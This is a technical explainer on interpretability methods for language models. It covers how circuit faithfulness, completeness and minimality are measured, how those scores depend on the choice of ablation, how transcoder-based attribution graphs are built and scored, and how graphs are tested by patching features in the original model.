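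### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences that used the same template but had three different names. These averages preserve the sentence's grammar but not the information about which name is repeated. The full model's logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the original. They calculated this percentage without subtracting the score of a fully ablated model.

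A circuit can pass this test and still leave out parts that the model uses. When the researchers ablated all the name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. Four of these already behaved much like name movers, while the rest attended to the names in different ways. The researchers suspect that the model developed these backups because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks with backup components.

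They therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit $C$ contains everything the model $M$ uses, then removing the same parts $K$ from both should leave them performing equally well. Writing $F$ for the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

and it should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. Suppose that a model has two identical mechanisms and a researcher finds only one. The circuit is perfectly faithful. But if she removes that mechanism from both, the circuit has nothing left, while the model carries on with the other, so the score is large.

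The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and every score was small. They then built subsets one part at a time, choosing each part to make the score as large as possible. The worst subset scored 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference (the faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence). The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no obvious meaning. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test, and these results don't show what is missing from it.

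Minimality checks for the opposite fault, parts that the circuit doesn't need. A backup head looks useless while the name movers are working, so the researchers allowed themselves to remove other parts $K$ before removing the part $v$ under test:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

For every part, they found some $K$ that made this at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. This threshold is low, and meeting it shows only that each part can matter under some condition.

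Faithfulness alone isn't enough to judge a circuit. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a naive version that left out the backup and negative heads. The naive circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model showed that the naive circuit was incomplete. When a search chose the worst-case subsets, the two circuits did about equally badly.

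Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error, a test that requires no ablation. If the model chooses a name by detecting which one is repeated, then repeating both should make it choose the wrong name more often. Before the part in which John gives away the milk, they inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day". This raised the rate at which the model favored the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence for the role of repetition, although they concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit.

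### How much the score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure comes from one way of running the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices a researcher has to make. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same six.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons or features |
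| Target of the ablation | A part's whole output, one connection, or a path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the value on another prompt, or a value from a run on noisy input |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Destroying the signal in a normal run, or restoring it in a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

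Removing whole heads is a less strict test than it looks, because the remaining heads can still send information to one another along every possible route, including routes that the explanation leaves out. For example, Wang and colleagues describe no direct connection from the previous token heads to the name movers, but their test left that connection intact.

When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the circuit's scores rose substantially. When they used the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the median score was well over 100%. This version is the closest to the published hypothesis, so a score that far above 100% counts against it. Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically significant only when whole heads were ablated. Ignoring token positions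 also lowered the scores.

Testing single connections instead of whole parts can also lower a circuit's score. Makou and colleagues found that apparent accuracy rose by as much as 0.85 when they kept every outgoing connection of each selected part, instead of only the connections their search had selected, so a circuit that looks nearly perfect on the looser test may hardly work when only the selected connections are kept.

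The result also depends on whether researchers average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues also tried dividing first, prompt by prompt, and got substantially higher percentages. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0, averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name produce very large percentages when dividing first, and some IOI prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

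The per-prompt percentages are a poor summary, but they show variation that the average hides. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average partly because it does too well on some prompts and badly on others, and these differences offset each other. It also scored consistently higher on sentences with the names in one order than in the other.

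Two more circuits had similar problems. One predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. It scored much higher when Miller and colleagues replaced the values of ablated connections with averages than when they used values from other prompts, and it scored lower when they followed the token positions in its specification. The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to zero with values from other prompts, because each paired prompt named an athlete from a different sport and so pushed the model towards a wrong answer. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate factual recall rather than find a full circuit.

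Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, which is a stronger claim than that scores are noisy. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. It computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with the value from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. But setting the value to zero removes the position information and breaks the program.

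Either answer can be right, because the connection is part of the computation only if the task includes working out positions. An earlier benchmark defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but tested search methods that patch in values from other prompts, and the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, and made all three methods work on connections, each method recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

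By the same reasoning, researchers studying a real model should choose the replacement to fit the claim. Zero ablation tests an explanation that includes what makes GPT-2 output a name at all. Using averages over similar sentences tests only how the model selects between names, given that it will output one. Some choices do have a right answer, such as ablating individual connections at individual positions when the claim is about them.

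### Stricter tests

A score of 0.87 has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the question of how high is high enough with statistical tests. Three of these are deliberately strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit should beat the full model on about half of the prompts and lose on the other half.
- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the rest of the model's score should bear no statistical relation to the full model's score.
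- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit themselves.

The tests covered two circuits compiled from programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit completes a repeated sequence, such as continuing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The greater-than circuit makes sure that the model gives a later end year for a war that began in 1741.

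| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a circuit can pass these tests. Of the other circuits, only small ones from toy transformers came close, and both circuits from GPT-2 Small failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' minimality result, because Wang and colleagues tested heads rather than connections, and could first remove other components that made a head look redundant.

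These tests also have limits. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would therefore pass, while one that always scores slightly too low would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

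A circuit that fails the strict tests can still be more faithful than a random one. Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones built from complete paths between input and output. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Khadka used a less demanding comparison, with random sets of connections of the same size as the circuit, and those scored zero on all seven new behaviours. A few hundred connections drawn at random from 32,000 are unlikely to link the input to the output at all, so beating them is much weaker evidence for a circuit.

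Removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the model was a less reliable check. When Shi and colleagues used values from paired prompts, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation, so they advise against judging a circuit only by how much damage its removal does.

These tests check only which parts belong to the circuit. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests what the parts do. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the researcher states what each part computes, then replaces the part's activation with one from a different input that should be equivalent if the statement is true. For example, if a part only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation with one from another even number should leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the stated role is wrong or incomplete.

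Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind to test their belief that the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the position of the repeated name, not the name itself. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the position signal instead, the effect was at least 88%. A faithfulness score could not have distinguished the two accounts, because the same heads would be in the circuit either way.

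Full causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left such experiments out of their study and think the method is often intractable. A researcher can still apply the idea to the few roles an explanation depends on most.

Some of the trouble with token positions comes from how methods search for circuits. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that common methods add up a connection's scores over all positions in the prompt. If a connection scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the total is zero and the search discards it. A connection with a small effect at every position can also outrank one that is vital at a single position.

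They measured both problems on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. When they ranked connections in a way that avoids cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the sample of prompts. The figures for overrated connections were almost the same. They then extended EAP to score each position separately, including the connections through which attention moves information between positions. On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary ones and were just as faithful.

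Positions are easy to treat separately when every prompt has the same length. When lengths vary, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both be labelled as the event. A language model can write these labels, and it did about as well as people when the researchers told it which tokens mattered most to the model under study. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, which excludes much natural text.

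### Rival circuits with equal scores

Even a perfect score may not identify the mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every possible circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each of its circuits on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

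For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, 45,543 in total. Most of these readings are incompatible with one another, because they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

An explanation can correctly predict the result of every intervention it covers without being the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They required that changing a step in the algorithm always have the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons in the network. Both algorithms met this requirement perfectly, and together they could be matched to neurons in 159 different ways.

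Two inputs that are each 0 or 1 allow only four combinations, which do little to constrain an explanation, and language models are very different from networks this simple. Some results suggest that richer behaviour helps, since the number of explanations fell as the researchers trained networks on more logic gates at once, up to about four. But the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models has to show why.

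Preferring the smallest circuit, a natural tie-breaker, did not single out one circuit in these experiments, and it is unclear why one extra neuron should rule out a completely different explanation. Someone who wants to predict or steer the model can use any explanation that succeeds at that, but the choice between them matters for learning which algorithm the network runs.

A series of blog posts by unruly abstractions studies the same problem in an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two neurons. Several of the network's subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* compares the best two by adding noise to the inputs and by using values far outside the training range, such as 10 in place of 1. Neither test showed that one was clearly better. In a second network, trained without noise, one subcircuit handled noisy inputs better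 and another handled extreme inputs better.

Interventions were better at telling the two subcircuits apart. The author changed the activations of neurons that the full network and a subcircuit share, and compared how their outputs responded. One subcircuit followed the full network slightly more closely than the other. Larger changes were uninformative because they pushed the neurons to the flat ends of their range, where all the subcircuits respond alike. In later tests, both subcircuits scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity, but the same one scored higher on completeness and independence. That subcircuit was still imperfect, because it implies that the neurons it leaves out don't matter, yet extreme changes to them altered the full network's output.

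Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but repeated searches can find some of the alternatives. Makou and colleagues found 75 copying circuits this way in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The connections that most of these circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and activations from prompts with rare words could substitute for activations from prompts with common ones. The ambiguity is milder than in the XOR networks because the circuits appear to be different selections from one redundant mechanism, not different algorithms.

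Makou and colleagues recommend running a search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. This helps protect a researcher from basing an explanation on a connection that one run happened to select. But where the model has several interchangeable routes, each run may select a different one, and this rule could then discard them all.

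## How an attribution graph is built and scored

A component circuit treats each MLP layer as a single part or leaves it out. Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between two names, for example, doesn't cover what the MLP layers compute. Attribution graphs cover these layers by replacing them with an approximation that is easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues described the method in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and to an 18-layer research model called 18L. Because the graph describes the approximation rather than the original model, the researchers also score how much of the model's computation the approximation captures.

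### Training a transcoder

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is less useful here because it breaks down the activations at a single point in the model and doesn't show how the layer turns its input into its output. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

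In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}$ is the stream that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads, the feature activations $\mathbf{f}^{(\ell)}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{\mathbf{m}}^{(\ell)}$ are

$$\mathbf{f}^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(\ell)}\,\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{m}}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(k\to\ell)}\,\mathbf{f}^{(k)}$$

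JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines what each feature responds to, and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ determines what it adds when active.

Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true MLP outputs, plus a penalty for active features:

$$\sum_{\ell}\left\|\hat{\mathbf{m}}^{(\ell)}-\mathbf{m}^{(\ell)}\right\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{(\ell)}\|\,f_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

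Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty barely grows once a feature is strongly active, so the second term is close to a count of active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse prediction.

The largest transcoder for 18L has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%, where 0% would be a perfect prediction. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. Its error is 21.7%, so by this measure the features fail to reproduce about a fifth of the output of the model's MLP layers.

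### Running the substitute without help

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's prediction. The simplest test is to run it and check whether its most likely next token matches the original model's. The best replacement model for 18L matched on 50% of the test tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% figure on a filtered set of tokens, so it doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary text. They sampled text at random and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes easy tokens, which would probably have raised the score. Because they kept only correct predictions, the test doesn't show whether the replacement model also makes the original's mistakes.

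An 11.5% error leads to many wrong tokens because errors build up across layers. Features in later layers read a stream that earlier errors have changed, and the transcoder was trained only on streams from the original model. A single bad error at any point can also change the answer. Image models have a similar problem. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports performance close to the original's when transcoders replaced only late layers, and worse performance when they replaced every layer at every position.

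### Why the corrected version always matches

To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model, which includes corrections specific to that prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and its normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales the stream before a layer reads it). They hold these values fixed and, at each layer and position, add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

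The resulting model matches the original's activations and logits exactly, by construction. Both models start with the same token vectors. If their residual streams agree before a layer, they also agree after it, because the recorded attention patterns move the same information and the predicted MLP output plus the error equals the true output. This holds for every layer up to the logits.

The transcoder's prediction and its error add up to the MLP layer's output even if the transcoder is bad. Suppose the layer writes 10 in some direction. A good transcoder might predict 9, leaving an error of 1. An untrained one might predict −3, leaving an error of 13.

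The substitute model can diverge from the original when an intervention changes a layer's input. Suppose the original layer squares its input, which is 3 on this prompt, while the transcoder doubles it. The original gives 9. The transcoder gives 6 and the error term adds 3, so the substitute also gives 9. If an intervention then lowers the input to 1, the original gives 1 but the substitute gives 2 + 3 = 5, because the error term keeps the value recorded on the unmodified prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the two models behave identically only on the given input.

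Even a transcoder with no error on its training text could compute its output differently from the part of the model it replaces, and fail on unfamiliar text. The important property is that the transcoder responds to interventions as the original does, which Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. Measuring it requires intervening on both.

### What an edge measures

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their graphs with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". The graph's nodes are tokens in the prompt, active features, errors and possible output tokens. The main paths lead from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching letter, and then to features that promote "DAG".

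With the attention patterns and denominators fixed, nothing between one feature's output and the next feature's threshold is nonlinear. The effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is therefore a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = f_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $f_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effective weight, which adds up every route from what the source writes to what the target reads. Some routes go straight along the residual stream, and others pass through attention heads. For a cross-layer feature, the weight is

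$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\left(\mathbf{d}_s^{(\ell)}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\;\mathbf{e}_t$$

where $\mathbf{d}_s^{(\ell)}$ is the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the vector the target uses to read the stream, and $J_{\ell\to t}$ describes how the stream and the attention heads carry information between them.

The input to a target, before its threshold is applied, is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, if a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes "D", the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If another feature contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes −0.5, the total is 3, and the target is active if its threshold is below 3. These sums are exact for the substitute model, but the effective weights include this prompt's attention patterns, so the edges may differ on another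 prompt.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output ends at any error node it reaches. The graph also doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to the positions they did.

One backward pass per target finds all its incoming edges. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source implementation. By default, it starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set makes up 95% of the probability. It can also start from a logit difference, such as "Austin" minus "Sacramento".

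### Influence and the two graph scores

A feature can matter a great deal without having an edge to the output, if it acts through other features. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on another is the total strength of all paths between them. With the rescaled edges in a matrix $A$, the influences are

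$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ covers paths of one step, $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, and so on.

In a small example graph, the output gets 0.75 of its input from one feature and 0.25 from an error node. The feature gets 0.8 of its input from a token and 0.2 from another error node.

| Where the path starts | Calculation | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.60 |
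| Error node feeding the feature | 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Error node feeding the output | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The influences add up to 1 because every path back from the output must end at a token or an error. The replacement score is the share that comes from tokens, which is 0.6 here.

The completeness score instead measures the share of each node's immediate inputs that doesn't come from errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence. In the tiny graph, the output has a weight of 1 and gets 0.75 of its input from a non-error source. The feature has a weight of 0.75 and gets 0.8 of its input from a non-error source. The completeness score is (1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8) / 1.75, or about 0.77.

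Errors lower completeness less than they lower the replacement score, because completeness counts a step even if the path leading to it starts at an error. If every node in a chain takes 0.1 of its input from an error, completeness stays at 0.9 however long the chain is, while the replacement score falls to 0.81 after two steps and 0.48 after seven.

Real graphs show the same gap. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37.

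Taking absolute values ignores cancellation between inputs. If a node receives inputs of +5, −5 and +1, the first two cancel and the net input equals the third, but the calculation assigns the third only 1/11 of the influence. Like the exact match, the scores also don't test whether the substitute uses the same mechanism as the model. They measure how much of the substitute's computation passes through features instead of errors, so a transcoder that made no errors on a prompt would get a perfect score even if it reached the answer by a different mechanism.

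Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, report a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both are higher than the "telephone" scores, but the models and prompts were different. The team also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable, so reconstruction error remains the training target.

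### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that account for 80% of the total. They then keep the strongest edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. They chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and 1/500 of the edges, and reduces completeness by about 20%.

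When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. On another acronym prompt, a looser threshold gave a more complete but much larger graph:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.70 to 0.87 takes more than four times as many nodes. On long texts, even the default thresholds leave a graph too large to read. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used the same thresholds on a 14-turn conversation, with one node per feature, layer and turn instead of one per token. Pruning cut the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, but the researchers still had to select a smaller graph by hand.

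The last step is to group similar features into supernodes. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat them as one unit because only the initial "D" matters for the acronym and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Features are often narrower than the concept a person has in mind. When Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", they found no feature active on all twelve.

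The researchers tried several ways to automate grouping features into supernodes, but none covered all the groupings they needed, so grouping involves judgement. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode, for example, includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They leave readers to check whether the groups make sense.

The simplified diagrams in papers are smaller than the pruned graphs, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score them. These diagrams often leave out necessary but dull features, such as one that marks the prompt as a maths problem. A completeness score of 0.70 for a pruned graph therefore does not apply to the diagram drawn from it.

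Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, scores the grouped version. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the site's replacement score counts only influence that flows from the tokens to the output through grouped features. In the tiny graph, this score would be zero if the researcher left the only feature ungrouped, however good the transcoder was. Anyone comparing two graph scores has to check whether each was computed on the full graph, the pruned graph or the groups.

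### Cross-layer or per-layer transcoders

The same steps work with a separate transcoder for each layer. Per-layer transcoders are easier to train, but their graphs are harder to read because models often repeat the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. For one analogy prompt about capitals, the average path from token to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

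A shorter path also has fewer places where a missing feature can interrupt it, but it may leave out something the model does. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph did not. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but describes the mechanism less accurately.

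Cross-layer transcoders have many more parameters than per-layer ones, because each feature needs a separate output vector for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a modest one for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and a larger one for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,844 hours. But they found that cross-layer transcoders did as well as or better than per-layer ones given the same training compute. For open models, the choice may depend on which transcoders have already been trained. In November 2025, those available for circuit-tracer included per-layer ones for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but cross-layer ones only for models of 1 and 2 billion.

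### Features or the model's own neurons

Ameisen and colleagues also built graphs from neurons. A graph that included every neuron would have no reconstruction errors but far too many nodes, so they set every neuron below a chosen activation level to zero and varied that level. For the graphs, they chose the level at which neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest transcoders. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on every measure, including reconstruction error, automatic interpretability ratings and graph scores.

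Later work has weakened the case against neurons. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits through them using gradients. In October, Cammarata argued that neurons had looked incoherent partly because of poor tools. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, but warns that this figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single function.

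Tigges and colleagues followed in November with tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An AI agent wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict the neuron's behaviour. In a fairly easy test, the second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. In a harder test, it predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the real values with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. This result covers only strong activations, which the researchers found have most of the effect on later layers.

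Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to group neurons from different layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A neuron graph of factual recall would therefore still need supernodes, but its parts would be readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, which matters for testing neuron graphs by intervention.

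These results don't overturn the 2025 comparison, because the two measure different things. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest neurons in each layer, whereas Ameisen and colleagues kept all those above a fixed level, and they used different models. The number of neurons is still a problem. After Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations, 320 neurons per layer remained on each token, as inneratom-ai points out, and that count excludes one group of neurons that the test never pruned. Claude's transcoder averages 235 active features per token in total, but it reproduces the model much less accurately, so it is smaller partly because it omits more.

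A neuron graph is also partly approximate. In Qwen and many other current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that the model computes from the stream, rather than a simple sum of contributions from earlier neurons, so researchers have to estimate the edges, usually from gradients. A transcoder graph has exact edges, but its units only approximate the model. For a narrow behaviour in an open model, neurons are now a reasonable first choice, because they are the model's own units and so need no training and leave no reconstruction errors. Transcoders still give a shorter graph for tracing a whole prompt from its tokens to the answer.

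## Testing a feature graph by intervening on the original model

Because an attribution graph describes the substitute model, Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Some of these responses would occur even if the graph described the wrong mechanism, so many confirmed predictions can be weaker evidence than they seem.

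### The order of work

1. Label the features and group them into supernodes.
2. Write down what each intervention should change and what it should leave alone.
3. Choose the layers to patch and the strength of the change.
4. Run the original model with the changed features.
5. Compare the later features and the output with the predictions.

Lindsey and colleagues finalized their feature labels and groups before measuring any effects. Otherwise, a researcher could relabel features until they fit an unexpected result.

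Feature labels are easy to get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, but most concepts have no complete list of examples to test.

In May 2026, Goel and colleagues described two features that both seem to stand for the colour green. Both are active on the same word of a question about the colour of grass, respond to similar texts and promote similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature mostly feeds features for hexadecimal colour codes, which suggested it would affect the answer to a question about the hex value of green. On that question, suppressing it changed the answer from the code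 for green to the code for blue.

They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five lookalike features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to change the output. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most strongly activate each feature, and 0.355 when also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it usually feeds. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence of what suppressing a feature will do.

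The written predictions should include what will stay the same. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", the "Digital" features act through "say D_" and the "Analytics" features act through "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. Both routes feed "say DA_". Suppressing "Digital" should therefore lower "say D_" and "say DA_" but leave "say _A" mostly unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing each word lowered the features for its own initial, and that "say DA_" responded to both words.

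### Constrained and iterative patching

A cross-layer feature contributes to the output of several MLP layers. Suppressing it by subtracting its contribution at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes 4 at layer 2 and 2 at layer 3, and in the original model, layer 3 outputs that 2 only because it receives the 4 from layer 2. Subtracting 4 at layer 2 already removes the 2 at layer 3, so subtracting another 2 at layer 3 brings the total change to 8 instead of 6.

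Constrained patching avoids this by working out the new MLP outputs in advance and holding the layers at those values. To multiply the activation $f_s$ of a feature $s$ by $\alpha$, the researcher sets the output of each MLP layer $\ell$ in the chosen range to

$$\tilde{\mathbf{m}}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{m}^{(\ell)} + (\alpha-1)\,f_s\,\mathbf{d}_s^{(\ell)}$$

where $\mathbf{m}^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's output on the unmodified prompt and $\mathbf{d}_s^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that the feature writes there. In the example, ablation ($\alpha = 0$) makes layer 2 lose 4 and layer 3 lose 2, whatever layer 3 would have computed from its new input. Reversing the activation ($\alpha = -1$) doubles both changes. After the last patched layer, the original MLP layers run as usual, but the researchers keep the attention patterns at their recorded values.

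The disadvantage is that MLP layers inside the patched range can't respond to the intervention. If the patch covers layers 1 to 5, it may change a feature that reads from layer 3, but it overwrites at least some of that feature's effects on layers 4 and 5. The patch also has to stop before the end of the model, because if it fixed every MLP output, the experiment would not test how the original layers respond.

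Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range after each change, so a change at layer 1 can alter features at layer 2, which can alter features at layer 3. It then puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model. This captures more of a feature's effects, but the transcoder computes those effects inside the range, and its errors can build up as the method repeatedly converts the stream into features and back.

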